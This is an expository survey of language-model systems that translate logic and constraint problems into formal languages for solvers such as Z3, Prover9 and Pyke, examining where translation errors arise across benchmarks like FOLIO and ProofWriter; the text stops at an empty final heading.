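# Language Models That Reason with Provers and Solvers: Where Translation Errors Arise

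## How a language model hands a problem to a solver

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can answer a question of logic by writing out its reasoning in English, but nothing in its construction prevents errors in that reasoning. A solver is an older, narrower program that takes premises and a conclusion in a formal language and works out, by fixed rules, whether the conclusion follows. In 2023 several research groups combined the two, so that the model translates the English problem into the formal language and the solver does the deduction. Computer scientists call the translation step formalization, or autoformalization when a program does it. The model can still mistranslate the problem, in which case the solver reasons correctly about a different problem from the one that was asked.

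Such a system works in five steps. First, the model reads the text. Second, it chooses a vocabulary of constants, which name the people and things in the problem, and predicates, which name properties and relations such as "is a member" or "is older than". Third, it writes each sentence of the text, and the question, as a formula in that vocabulary. Fourth, a script passes the formulas to the solver, which returns a verdict. The solver's run is the only part of the process that carries a mathematical guarantee. Fifth, a fixed rule or another call to the model turns the verdict into an answer that a person can read.

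### Entailment and satisfiability

The usual formal language is first-order logic. A formula such as Member(Ben) applies a predicate to a constant. The connectives ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or") and → ("if … then") build larger formulas. The quantifier ∀x means "for every x" and ∃x means "for at least one x", so ∀x (Cat(x) → Swims(x)) means that every cat swims.

To interpret a set of formulas is to pick a collection of objects and lay down which of them have which properties. The set is satisfiable if at least one interpretation makes all its formulas true. Premises P entail a conclusion C if C is true under every interpretation that makes P true. Put the other way round, no interpretation may make P true and C false:

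P entails C exactly when P together with ¬C is unsatisfiable.

A program that can test satisfiability can also test whether premises P entail a conclusion C, by adding ¬C to P and looking for a contradiction. Running the test with ¬C and again with C distinguishes the possible answers. If P with ¬C is unsatisfiable, C is true given the premises. If P with C is unsatisfiable, C is false. If both combinations are satisfiable, the premises leave the matter open. If neither is satisfiable, the premises contradict each other. Contradictory premises entail everything, so a system that ran only the first test would then answer "true" to any question.

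Solvers differ in how they search. *A Closer Look at Tool-based Logical Reasoning with LLMs* (Lam, Thatikonda and Shareghi, 2024) compares three common ones. Prover9 rewrites the formulas as simple clauses and repeatedly combines them into new ones. Microsoft's Z3 looks for truth values that satisfy all the constraints and backtracks when it finds a conflict; it also handles arithmetic, arrays and other data types. Pyke is a rule engine that starts from a list of facts and applies if-then rules to them. It has limited support for ∃ and no built-in exclusive "either … or", so it is unsuitable for harder problems. Each tool has its own notation, which the model must produce exactly.

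| Solver | "Nice, blue people are kind" |
|---|---|
| Z3 | `ForAll([x], Implies(And(nice(x), blue(x)), kind(x)))` |
| Prover9 | `∀x ((nice(x) ∧ blue(x)) → kind(x))` |
| Pyke | `nice($x, True) && blue($x, True) >>> kind($x, True)` |

### A worked example

Take a short problem: "Only members vote. Ben is a member. Does Ben vote?"

The word "only" limits who votes. Whoever votes is a member, and the sentence is silent on whether every member bothers. A faithful translation is therefore:

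- ∀x (Vote(x) → Member(x))
- Member(Ben)
- Question: Vote(Ben)

The solver first adds ¬Vote(Ben). An interpretation in which Ben is a member who stays at home makes all three formulas true, so there is no contradiction. The solver then replaces ¬Vote(Ben) with Vote(Ben), and an interpretation in which Ben is a member who votes satisfies that set too. Because both sets are satisfiable, the correct answer is "unknown", and this is the answer returned.

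Now suppose the model writes the arrow the wrong way round, as ∀x (Member(x) → Vote(x)), or "all members vote". Together with Member(Ben), this gives Vote(Ben) in a single step. Adding ¬Vote(Ben) produces a contradiction, so the solver returns "true". That answer is wrong, even though the solver can print a valid proof of Vote(Ben) from the formulas it was given.

Language models do make this error in practice. In *Automated Theorem Provers Help Improve Large Language Model Reasoning*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2024) examined translations by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro, and built a repair rule for reversed implications because they had seen the models make such errors.

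### Open worlds, closed worlds and the test sets

"Unknown" is the right answer about Ben only under the open-world assumption, which treats a statement as unknown if the premises neither prove nor refute it. The closed-world assumption treats any statement that the premises do not prove as false. For example, if a railway timetable lists no train at 9:15, readers conclude that there isn't one. Under this assumption, the faithful translation yields "no, Ben does not vote". The answer changes although the formulas and the deduction are the same, so the rule that maps verdicts to answers has to match the assumption used in the test.

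*ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) defines both conventions and supplies questions for each. Its test set, also called ProofWriter, consists of small artificial theories in templated English ("If someone is blue then they are kind"), with questions that take up to five steps of deduction. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduces PrOntoQA. A program generates its questions from an invented world represented in first-order logic. Each answer is either true or false, and McGinness and Baumgartner note that the answers are the same under either convention.

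Two other datasets are closer to ordinary language. For *FOLIO*, Schoelkopf, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had computer science students and researchers write stories about real-world topics. Each sentence has a matching first-order formula, and each conclusion has a label of true, false or unknown. *AR-LSAT* (2021) collects analytical puzzles from the American Law School Admission Test, in which a few rules limit how a few participants can be arranged.

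The formulas in FOLIO can be used not only to score answers but also as reference formulas, translations that a study takes as correct and compares others against. But in *LINC*, Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023) found faults in 22 of the 204 problems in the FOLIO validation set they used. In four, a formula had unbalanced parentheses. In ten, the number of formulas did not match the number of premises. In the remaining eight, the expert formulas ran but led to a different answer from the label, so either the formula or the label was wrong, though people had written both.

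### What the guarantee covers

A solver-aided system's answer is guaranteed to be correct if the solver is sound and the translation is faithful. A solver is sound if its input supports every verdict it returns. A translation is faithful if it has the same meaning as the source text under at least one reasonable reading.

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *SatLM*, give the argument in symbols. The text describes some facts Φ and asks for the value of Q. The model reads the text and writes its own versions, Φ̂ and Q̂. The solver then looks for a value a that makes the following formula true, where V stands for all the variables in the translation:

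∀V (Φ̂ ⇒ Q̂ = a)

If the model has written x + y = 3 and x − y = 1 and the question asks for x − 2, the solver finds x = 2 and y = 1 and returns 0. This shows that 0 follows from Φ̂. Treating 0 as an answer about Φ requires assuming that Φ̂ and Q̂ match what the text describes, and the solver does not test that assumption. Ye and colleagues state the assumption explicitly, and Lam and colleagues include the same condition when they describe the method's advantages.

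A wrong translation can still lead to a right answer. With the reversed rule about voting, the solver correctly answers "yes" to "Is Ben a member?", because that answer doesn't depend on the faulty formula. So a correct answer is only weak evidence of a faithful translation, and a study that scores only final answers will miss some mistranslations.

Another case the guarantee does not cover is a system that reports "unknown" when its solver runs out of time, because failing to find a proof within the time limit shows nothing. The guarantee also does not cover a system that leaves the last step to a language model, since the model can misreport a correct verdict.

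Even a better solver could not check the translation, because entailment and satisfiability apply to formulas, and "Only members vote" is an English sentence. Before a program can compare the sentence with a formula, someone has to give it a formal meaning, which is itself a translation. A solver can compare two formulas by testing whether each entails the other, so it can check a translation against a formula known to be right. But that formula also came from a translation, and its correctness depends on the person or program that produced it. Similarly, the proof assistant Lean checks every step of a mathematical proof but cannot check whether the formal theorem being proved matches its intended meaning.

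McGinness and Baumgartner compared a language model's translations with trusted ones. They hand-wrote a grammar that turns each PrOntoQA sentence into first-order logic, then used an automated prover to check whether the resulting formulas entailed the model's. The method works well on PrOntoQA because a program generated its sentences from a small set of patterns. They caution that a trusted translation may not be available in more realistic settings.

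A trusted translation is harder to define for natural prose, because sentences can be ambiguous. "All the members did not vote" can mean that no member voted or that some did not. Schoelkopf and colleagues report that one sentence can have several translations that are not equivalent, and they drew up a protocol to keep their annotators consistent. They used a logic engine to check that the formulas were well formed and that the labels agreed with them, but human reviewers had to judge whether the formulas meant the same as the English.

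Unstated knowledge makes the standard even harder to define. Lam and colleagues give the premise "People like Mark love bbq" and ask whether Mark is human. Any reader knows that he is, but the text does not contain "Mark is human", and a solver with only the literal translation cannot derive it. The FOLIO annotators filled such gaps by adding the missing common knowledge to both the English and the formulas. Language models sometimes fill them unprompted. Ye and colleagues show a translation that correctly added that red is a primary colour. Such additions are useful when they are true and the question needs them, but the solver uses invented facts as premises in the same way.

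### Errors that stop the solver and errors that do not

McGinness and Baumgartner divide translation errors into two classes. A syntactic error prevents the tool from parsing its input. For example, the model might write "-?" where the logic program needs "?-", or leave an English sentence among the formulas. The run stops with an error message, and the system can count the failure, discard the attempt or ask for another. A semantic error, such as the reversed voting rule, parses without an error message but leads to a wrong output.

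Their definition of a semantic error requires the output to be wrong. It is more useful to count every unfaithful formula that the tool accepts, even if the answer is correct, because the same formula may lead to a wrong answer to another question.

The same typing mistake can be a syntactic error in one tool's language and a semantic error in another's, which is one reason to be wary of comparing error counts across tools. Lam and colleagues mention a model that writes "Jompuses(x)" for "Jompus(x)", using an invented noun from PrOntoQA, and count this among the small slips that make a solver throw an error. Z3 requires a declaration for each function, so the undeclared name is a syntactic error that halts it. Prover9 requires no declarations, so it can treat the misspelt name as a new predicate that no premise mentions. The error is then semantic, and an answer that should have been "true"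 comes back as "unknown".

Some semantic errors show up in the solver's output. Ye and colleagues had a model translate a puzzle about a dog that is 30 inches long overall, with a tail half as long as its body and a head a sixth as long as its body. The model left out the body and wrote that the tail and head together make up the whole dog, with the tail at half of the total and the head at a sixth. That requires 15 and 5 to add up to 30, so the solver reported that the formulas had no solution. In another puzzle, three numbers sum to 500, but the model defined a total without setting it equal to 500, so the solver found more than one solution. When a puzzle is supposed to have exactly one answer, either result is a good reason to reject the translation.

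These checks help less on other kinds of problem. When a question can be answered true, false or unknown, a result that neither proves nor disproves the statement may be correct. A consistency check also misses a reversed rule, because "all members vote" is as consistent as "only members vote".

### Logic-LM, SatLM and LINC

Researchers have worked for decades on turning English into logic, a task called semantic parsing. By 2023, a general-purpose language model could do this passably after seeing a handful of examples in its prompt, with no special training. Three systems from that year set the pattern for most later work. All three were compared with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning in English and then answers.

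*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) used different formal languages for different kinds of problem. The model wrote facts and rules for Pyke on ProofWriter and PrOntoQA, and first-order formulas for Prover9 on FOLIO. It translated puzzles about the order of objects into variables and constraints for a Python constraint solver, and the law school puzzles into constraints for Z3. When a run failed, the system could send the faulty formulas and the solver's error message back to the model, along with examples of common mistakes and their fixes. It could repeat this until the formulas ran or it reached the attempt limit. If they still failed, the system fell back on step-by-step reasoning.

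On AR-LSAT, GPT-4's formulas ran for only about a third of the questions before any repair, so most of the answers behind that score came from the fallback, ordinary reasoning in English.

Pan and colleagues note that the repair loop is also limited, because a formula that the solver can run may still misrepresent the problem. With GPT-4 on FOLIO, repair raised the share of runnable translations from 79.9% to 85.8%, while accuracy among the runnable ones fell from 80.4% to 79.9%. Error messages describe syntax problems, so they give the model no new information about the English sentence.

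With GPT-3.5, the main reported gain over step-by-step reasoning averaged a little under a fifth. This is a relative improvement, so it looks larger than the percentage-point change in correct answers. With GPT-4 the average gain was smaller, and on PrOntoQA GPT-4 did clearly better without the solver.

Ye and colleagues used one solver, Z3, throughout SatLM. The model wrote a specification in a simplified Python notation, with the English beside the formulas as comments, which they found made the translation more accurate. The specification is declarative, meaning that it states the problem's conditions but no procedure for solving it. Earlier systems had asked models to write ordinary programs that compute the answer, which still required the model to plan the solution, whereas a declarative translation leaves both the planning and the computation to the solver.

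SatLM did not attempt repairs, and it gave no answer when Z3 reported an error, a contradiction or more than one solution. It beat step-by-step reasoning on every test set used to compare them, usually by a wide margin, and scored close to perfect on ProofWriter. Its ProofWriter score is not comparable with those of Logic-LM and LINC, because SatLM used the closed-world version and they used the open-world version, which allows a third answer.

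LINC used first-order logic and Prover9 for every problem, with eight examples from FOLIO in the prompt. The model translated each problem ten times, with some randomness so that the translations differed. Prover9 ran each translation, and the system discarded those with syntax errors and took the most common verdict among the rest. If verdicts tied, it took the one that came up first. On ProofWriter, all three models that Olausson and colleagues tested did much better with LINC than with step-by-step reasoning. On FOLIO, the two weaker models improved, while GPT-4 scored slightly lower with the solver than without it, though the difference was not statistically significant.

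Voting protects against mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next. If three translations out of ten reverse the voting rule, the other seven outvote them. But if the model tends to misread "only" and reverses the rule in seven attempts, the wrong answer wins, even though the seven proofs supporting it are valid.

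## Experiments that change the solver, the grammar or the wording

Logic-LM, SatLM and LINC differed in their models, prompts, solvers and treatment of failed runs, so any of these could explain a gap between their scores. Later experiments keep the problems fixed and change one part of the pipeline at a time, which makes it easier to see where errors arise.

### The same problems with three solvers

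To compare solvers, Lam and colleagues paired each of four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Gemini-1.0-Pro and Cohere's Command R+) with Z3, Prover9 and Pyke. They used 200 problems from each of PrOntoQA, FOLIO and six versions of ProofWriter. Every prompt contained one worked example, and within a test set only that example's notation changed between solvers. The system had no repair loop or fallback, so a translation that failed to run scored zero. All four models are now obsolete and their scores don't reflect current performance, but the results still show how much the choice of solver matters.

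The study gives two numbers for each pairing. The executable rate is the share of translations that the solver could run, and accuracy is the share of all problems that the system answered correctly. They are related as follows:

accuracy = executable rate × accuracy among executed translations

On FOLIO with Prover9, 84% of GPT-4o's translations ran and 66.5% of all answers were right, so accuracy among the translations that ran was 66.5/84, or 79%. The translation failed to run on 16% of problems, and it ran but led to a wrong answer on another 17.5%. The table gives the same calculation for other pairings with GPT-4o.

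| Test set and solver | Ran | Right among those that ran | Right overall | Points lost before execution | Points lost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO, Prover9 | 84.0% | 79.2% | 66.5% | 16.0 | 17.5 |
| FOLIO, Z3 | 40.0% | 90.0% | 36.0% | 60.0 | 4.0 |
| Open-world ProofWriter, Prover9 | 97.3% | 98.3% | 95.7% | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Open-world ProofWriter, Z3 | 75.0% | 98.9% | 74.2% | 25.0 | 0.8 |
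| Open-world ProofWriter, Pyke | 99.8% | 79.3% | 79.2% | 0.2 | 20.7 |

GPT-4o translated the same English sentences for Z3 and Pyke, but the rows suggest that its errors nearly always stop Z3 and almost never stop Pyke. Gemini shows a similar split on open-world ProofWriter, where it lost 2 points after execution with Z3 and 24 with Prover9. The rate of silent errors therefore depends on both the model and the tool, so it is risky to quote a rate for the model alone.

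Accuracy among executed translations is also hard to compare across solvers, because each solver ran a different subset of the problems. Z3's 90% on FOLIO covers only the 40% of translations that ran, and those may well have been the easier problems. The 90% therefore doesn't show that Z3 would have beaten Prover9 if more of its translations had run.

The counting rules also differ between tools. Lam and colleagues recorded a run-time error when Z3 found that the premises contradicted each other, a check they describe only for Z3. Some semantic errors therefore count as failed runs for Z3, which makes its executed translations look more accurate.

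Lam and colleagues also measured how closely accuracy follows the executable rate across models and test sets. They report correlations of 0.98 for Prover9, 0.82 for Z3 and 0.94 for Pyke, and infer that a translation that Prover9 can run is probably correct. The first two figures look swapped. The sixteen model-and-dataset rows in their main results give about 0.91 for Prover9 and above 0.99 for Z3, and elsewhere they write that Z3's executable rate reflects its accuracy. Some correlation is expected anyway, because the executable rate is one of the two factors that make up accuracy. The correlation would be high even if a fifth of the executed translations were wrong for every model and test set.

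Executable rates can also change even if the prompt stays the same. When Lam and colleagues reran SatLM on ProofWriter with GPT-3.5, the share of translations that ran fell from 99% to 20% because the model had begun to leave out the closing bracket of Z3's "for all" function. The earlier SatLM and Logic-LM papers did not report this problem, and Lam and colleagues suspect that the hosted model had changed. They repaired missing brackets in their own Z3 runs, so the Z3 figures in the table are higher than the raw output would have produced.

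### Wrong answers that are not mistranslations

It is tempting to read "points lost after execution" as the rate of semantic errors. But several other faults end up in that column.

The solver, or the script around it, can fail on a good translation. On ProofWriter, GPT-4o lost 20.7 points after execution with Pyke but 1.7 with Prover9, whereas misread sentences should have hurt it with every tool. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found nearly the same gap with GPT-4 in *Adaptive Selection of Symbolic Languages for Improving LLM Logical Reasoning*. Pyke ran 98.5% of the translations and answered 79.5% of those correctly, while Prover9 ran 97.8% and answered 96.9% of those correctly. Because two research groups found this pattern with different models, Pyke's rule engine, its notation or the code that reads its output is a more likely cause than misreading, though neither group separated these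 three possibilities.

Missing common knowledge, like the unstated fact that Mark is human, is another source. Labels can be wrong too, as some in FOLIO are.

Lam and colleagues print one example of a translation that ran but gave the wrong answer, and it turns out to be a label problem. The story has six premises, of which only the fifth appears here in its original wording:

- Every alien is an extraterrestrial.
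- Anyone who comes from Mars is an alien.
- Extraterrestrials are never human.
- Anyone who comes from Earth is human.
- "Marvin cannot be from Earth and from Mars."
- Unless Marvin comes from Earth, he is an extraterrestrial.

The question is whether Marvin is an alien, and the FOLIO label is "false". GPT-3.5-Turbo translated the fifth premise as ¬(FromEarth(marvin) ∧ FromMars(marvin)), and Z3 answered "unknown". Lam and colleagues blame the model. They write that its formula entails that Marvin is from neither planet, and they propose an exclusive "or" instead.

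The formula does not imply this. ¬(A ∧ B) rules out only the case in which A and B are both true, so Marvin may come from Earth, from Mars or from somewhere else. The English sentence literally means the same. The formula is also redundant, because the other premises imply that anyone from Earth is human, so not extraterrestrial, so not an alien, so not from Mars.

No plausible reading of the fifth premise supports the label either. Read literally, the premise allows Marvin to be a human from Earth, and so not an alien, or a Martian, and so an alien. Reading it as an exclusive "or" leaves both possibilities open. If it means that Marvin is from neither planet, he must be an extraterrestrial, but the premises don't settle whether he is an alien. The answer is "unknown" under all three readings, so GPT-3.5-Turbo and Z3 were right, although the study scored them as wrong.

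A failed run can also hide a semantic error. Another of the paper's examples includes the premise "An animal is either a rabbit or a squirrel" and asks whether Rock is a turtle. The run crashed because the model wrote "Exist" instead of "Exists" in its Z3 code. The model had also dropped the word "animal", so its formula made everything a rabbit or a squirrel, including Rock, though nothing in the text identifies Rock as an animal. With the spelling corrected, Z3 would have answered "unknown", which matches the label, so the system would have earned a point despite the doubtful translation.

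Some runs fail without any translation error, so counting every failure as a faulty formalization would overstate translation errors. In *Zebra* puzzles, the task is to work out who lives in which house from a list of clues. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025) had GPT-4o encode the same puzzles in Python and in Prolog. For puzzles with four houses and six features, the Python version scored 65% and the Prolog version scored zero. The Prolog runs failed with a stack overflow because the engine ran out of memory for its search.

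### Forcing valid syntax

Constrained decoding prevents syntax errors while the model is generating its output. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it gives every possible next token a score. In constrained decoding, a program erases the scores of tokens that would break the grammar of the formal language, so the model can't choose them. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (2025) applies this to temporal logic, the logic of "always", "until" and "eventually", and can guarantee that every output is grammatical. A grammatical output can still be a wrong translation, because a formula meaning "all members vote" would pass the check even if the original sentence was "all voters are members".

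Chen (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning*, measured how the constraint affects accuracy on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require general knowledge, such as whether Leonardo da Vinci trained Jackson Pollock. Llama2-7B, a small model from 2023, wrote relevant facts and rules in English. A model then translated them into a program of logical rules for Clingo, an answer set programming solver, which searches for sets of facts that satisfy the rules.

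With the constraint on, failed runs fell from 17.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy rose from 48.5% to 54.5%. But among the runs that produced an answer, accuracy fell from about 59% to about 55%, which is not much better than guessing on a yes-or-no test. Llama2-7B reasoning step by step in English scored 60.6%.

The comparison also has a flaw that probably favours the constraint. The constrained system translated with CodeQwen1.5-7B, a model specialized in code, while the unconstrained system used Llama2-7B throughout. Part of the 6-point gain may be due to the better translator.

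Chen attributes the remaining gap to semantic errors in translation by ruling out other causes. Both approaches get their facts from the same kind of prompt, Clingo's deduction is deterministic, and syntax errors have almost disappeared. In one of Chen's examples, the solver cannot connect a premise that mentions "1519" with another that mentions "16th century". However, missing premises probably account for some of the gap too, because a model reasoning in English can still reach the answer when it has left out a fact, whereas a solver cannot.

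Lam and colleagues also found that accuracy fell among executed runs. When they gave GPT-4o four worked examples for FOLIO instead of one, the share of its Z3 translations that ran rose from 40% to 51%. Accuracy among those that ran fell from 90% to 77%, so overall accuracy rose by only 3.5 points. A likely explanation is that the translations that no longer had syntax errors were for harder problems, on which the model also makes other mistakes.

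### Rewording the same concept

The standard test sets use the same wording throughout a problem, whereas ordinary writing often varies it. If a ProofWriter problem describes someone as "kind" in one sentence, it uses "kind" wherever that property comes up again, so a model can copy the word into its predicate and never has to decide whether two expressions mean the same thing.

Lam and colleagues tried to measure the effect of vocabulary by comparing PrOntoQA, which uses invented nouns, with a version of ProofWriter of similar depth. Average accuracy on PrOntoQA was 31 points higher than on ProofWriter when the solver was Pyke, and about 1 point lower when it was Prover9. But the two datasets differ in more than vocabulary, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of wording alone.

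In *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning Across Linguistically Diversified Texts?*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote existing problems so that the same concept appears in different words. For example, "student" in one sentence might become "pupil" in another. They looked for expressions that occur at least twice in a problem and replaced some occurrences with synonyms, paraphrases or rearranged sentences. They then used an automatic similarity measure to filter out rewrites that had drifted from the original meaning. In PrOntoQA, they first had to replace invented nouns such as "wumpus" with real words, because invented nouns have no synonyms.

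This experiment rewords the problems but keeps the logic, the labels and the solver the same. If the rewording preserves the meaning, a drop in accuracy most likely comes from the translation. GPT-4's average accuracy over six combinations of test set and solver fell from 88% to 57%. The table shows four of these combinations, including results for Logical Deduction, a set of puzzles about the order of objects.

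| Test set, with GPT-4 translating | Original wording | Reworded | Reworded, with a table of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 73.8% | 44.2% | 68.3% |
| PrOntoQA | 90.5% | 46.4% | 87.1% |
| ProofWriter, Prover9 | 95.5% | 65.4% | 91.8% |
| Logical Deduction | 96.0% | 72.0% | 82.8% |

(Li and colleagues summarize the overall fall in their text as 0.51 to 0.24, but the figures they tabulate are mostly much higher than that.)

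The main fault, termed symbol drift, was that the model gave one concept two names. Suppose a problem contains the rule "every student pays a fee" and later the sentence "Ana is a pupil". A model that writes Student(x) → PaysFee(x) and then Pupil(ana) has translated each sentence reasonably, but the solver cannot connect the two predicates and returns "unknown". Checking each formula against its own sentence could miss this.

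Li and colleagues measured the drift with a score:

SDS = (1/|V|) × Σ (|f(v)| − 1)

The sum runs over the set of concepts V, and f(v) is the set of symbols that the model used for concept v. A score of 0 means one symbol per concept. GPT-4 scored 0.06 on the original PrOntoQA problems and 0.46 on the reworded ones, or nearly one surplus symbol for every two concepts.

In most of the test sets, rewording barely changed the number of translations that failed to parse or run, but logic errors rose sharply. Logical Deduction was the exception. Its Python constraint solver requires the model to define every variable before using it, so a second, undefined name for an object stops the run. As with the misspelt "Jompuses", a mistake that causes an error in one tool can go unreported in another.

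Faults in the rewrites can explain only part of GPT-4's losses on the reworded texts. In strict logic, "pupil" and "student" are different predicates until someone states that they coincide. Human and model raters gave the rewritten sets average scores between 4.2 and 4.9 out of 5 for preserving meaning and logic, so a few rewrites probably did change them. But GPT-4 recovered most of its losses on the same texts, as the last column of the table shows, when Li and colleagues had it keep a running table of concepts. Each new phrase either joined an existing row or received a new symbol, and a phrase like "popular show" became Popular(x) ∧ Show(x). Keeping track of concepts this way could not have restored the answers if the rewrites had broken the logic.

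Simply telling the model to use consistent symbols, with examples, made no significant difference. The table of concepts fixed only one kind of mistake, the inconsistent use of symbols. Li and colleagues checked the errors on reworded ProofWriter problems by hand and found that consistent symbols had corrected about half of them. Most of the remaining errors came from mistranslated logical relations.

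### Choosing the formal language

Changing the solver usually changes the language too, so it is hard to tell which of them caused a difference in results. In *Intermediate Languages Matter*, Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025) partly separated the two effects by comparing Pyke, answer set programming and two notations for first-order logic, across seven models and eight prompt styles. Prover9 was the solver for both first-order notations. For these, the model either wrote the syntax of NLTK, a Python library, directly or wrote textbook symbols such as ∀ and →, which a parser converted.

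Averaged over PrOntoQA and ProofWriter, the textbook notation scored 65.3%, NLTK 60.4%, answer set programming 53.9% and Pyke 45.8%. The first two are both first-order notations and use the same solver, so the 5-point difference between them is the best measure of the effect of notation. However, the standard errors are between 2.5 and 3 points, so the difference may be chance. Which of the two did better also varied by model. A DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters scored 33% with the textbook notation and 16% with NLTK, while the much larger DeepSeek-V3 scored 77% with the textbook notation and 84% with NLTK.

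The gap between Pyke and answer set programming can be much wider in some settings. An earlier paper, *Making LLMs Reason?* (Beiser and Penz, 2025), found differences of up to 53 points in overall accuracy and up to 49 points in accuracy among the translations that executed.

*Intermediate Languages Matter* shows that a limit on output length can look like a translation failure. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, scored 21% with textbook notation when the experiment capped its output at 2,048 tokens. It scored 85% with a cap of 20,480, so most of its apparent failures to write logic came from running out of tokens.

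A system can choose the language that suits each problem. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 pick between Pyke, Prover9 and Z3 before translating. The need for a choice is clearest on Logical Deduction, where only 32% of GPT-4's first-order translations ran, though 89% of those that ran gave the right answer. Its Z3 translations ran 94% of the time and led to 90% accuracy overall. On a mixture of PrOntoQA, ProofWriter and Logical Deduction, choosing per problem scored 96%, against 80% for the best single language. Within each test set, it beat the best single language by only about a point, so nearly all of the benefit comes from matching the tool to the type of puzzle.

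In *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition*, Xu, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) built a similar system with four solvers. GPT-4o picked the intended solver 98% of the time and answered 92% of a mixed test set correctly. It scored 29% when solvers were assigned at random, though many of those assignments gave a problem to a solver that could not handle it. Solver selection is now an ordinary component of such systems. The prompt that chooses a solver in *SymbolLKG* (2026) restricts Pyke to simple questions without an exclusive "or", a limitation that Lam and colleagues had run into on FOLIO.

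### What newer models change

In Xu and colleagues' tests, choosing the right tool was easier than writing valid code for it. DeepSeek-V3.1, a 2025 model, picked the intended solver 99% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o, but reached only 73% accuracy on the mixed set. Most of its failures were invalid formal code, even though the system sent syntax errors back to the model for correction, according to the paper's 2025 preprint. Newer models therefore do not necessarily write better syntax for obscure tools.

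Fine-tuning can raise a model's score. Three small open models scored between 8% and 26% on the mixed set, and invalid code caused 60 to 80% of their errors. After fine-tuning on about 5,000 samples that GPT-4o had formalized, they scored between 41% and 60%.

In most of GPT-4o's own failures in the same system, the code ran but the answer was wrong. Xu and colleagues call these semantic errors, but the category includes every wrong answer that fits none of their other categories, even when the model misreported a correct verdict. The number of semantic errors is therefore an upper limit on the number of mistranslations.

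The easier test sets are no longer very informative about strong models. In Beiser and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek-V3 scored up to 99.8% by reasoning in English, without a solver. The rewording experiments show more, since DeepSeek-V3 was among the models whose scores fell. On ProofWriter with Prover9, its score dropped from 99% to 53% when the wording varied, then rose to 87% with the table of concepts. Newer models may use symbols consistently without such a table, but a near-perfect score on the original wording is not evidence that they do.

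## Comparisons of solver-aided and unaided reasoning

The 2023 systems handed the deduction to a solver because language models often reasoned badly on their own. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, have weakened that reason for using a solver. If a model can do the deduction reliably, translating the problem for a solver mainly adds another source of error.

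*Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's reasoning model on ProofWriter, PrOntoQA and Logical Deduction. Each model answered the problems both by reasoning in English and by translating them for a solver. Neither method allowed a second attempt, and the system guessed at random when a translation failed to run. Averaged over the three test sets, the solver changed each model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Both methods scored 100% on PrOntoQA, and all four models did slightly worse with the solver on Logical Deduction.

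The solver helped a little on ProofWriter, where Gemini gained the most, going from 96.4% to 98.66%. Claude and GPT-5 also scored exactly 98.66% with the solver. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke attribute the solver-aided errors mainly to predicates that the model defined twice, but identical scores from three models suggest a shared cause, such as faulty labels or the code around the solver. GPT-5 reached 99.6% without a solver once its prompt included worked examples.

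Some smaller models are much better at reasoning in English than at writing logic for a solver. GPT-5-nano scored 98.8% on ProofWriter in English and 45.0% with the solver. Qwen3-32B, an open model, improved from 90.2% to 95.0% with the solver.

### Scheduling and puzzle problems

These test sets are too easy to separate the two methods. Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025), in *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, used harder material. In a constraint satisfaction problem, the task is to give each of several variables a value without breaking any of the stated constraints. Three of their four domains imitate everyday planning:

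- Calendar scheduling: find a meeting time that avoids everyone's other engagements.
- Trip planning: put cities in an order that fits the available direct flights and the required length of each stay.
- Meeting planning: visit as many friends as possible in a day, given where each one will be and how long travel takes.

The fourth domain is logic-grid puzzles, like the Zebra puzzles described earlier. Amonkar and colleagues took 100 problems from each domain and formalized the constraints by hand, so that a program could accept any valid plan in the three planning domains.

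The experiments covered four reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B, o3-mini and GPT-5) and two non-reasoning models (DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B). Each model answered the problems directly, then wrote Python programs to find the answers, then wrote code for Z3. The prompt's single example showed only the format. If the code crashed or found no plan, the model received the resulting message and could rewrite its code up to five times.

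Writing code did worse than answering directly in 12 of the 16 pairings of a reasoning model with a domain, and in 4 of the 8 with an ordinary model. The total is 16 of 24, although the paper's abstract gives 15, which may have come from a different count, the 15 pairings in which Python beat Z3. The disadvantage was most consistent on trip planning. Qwen2.5-32B, the weakest model, did better when it wrote code.

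A tally like this gives a one-point lead the same weight as a thirty-point lead. With 100 problems per domain, each score has a standard error of up to 5 points, so some of the narrower wins may be due to chance. The tally is still good evidence against the idea that translation is generally better, since the models had five chances to fix their code but no comparable help when they answered directly.

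Python's lead over Z3 is a little surprising, because with Python the model also had to write the search. Amonkar and colleagues point out that models see more general Python in training.

### Why translation did not scale better

Amonkar and colleagues had good reason to expect translation to degrade less than direct answering as problems grow. With n variables that can each take d values, there are dⁿ possible assignments, so ten variables with ten values each give ten billion. A model that answers directly has to search that space, but a model that translates only has to describe it, and the length of the description grows roughly linearly with the length of the problem.

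Accuracy still fell steeply as the number of constraints grew. The comparison excludes calendar scheduling, which was too easy to show much. In 10 of the remaining 12 pairings, Python programs scored less than half as well on the fifth of problems with the most constraints as on the fifth with the fewest, even with repairs.

One likely reason is that a single wrong constraint can spoil a plan, and problems with more constraints give the model more chances to get one wrong. Suppose a model states each constraint correctly 98% of the time and its mistakes are independent. It would get every constraint right in 82% of problems with 10 constraints, but in only 36% of problems with 50.

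### What repair could not fix

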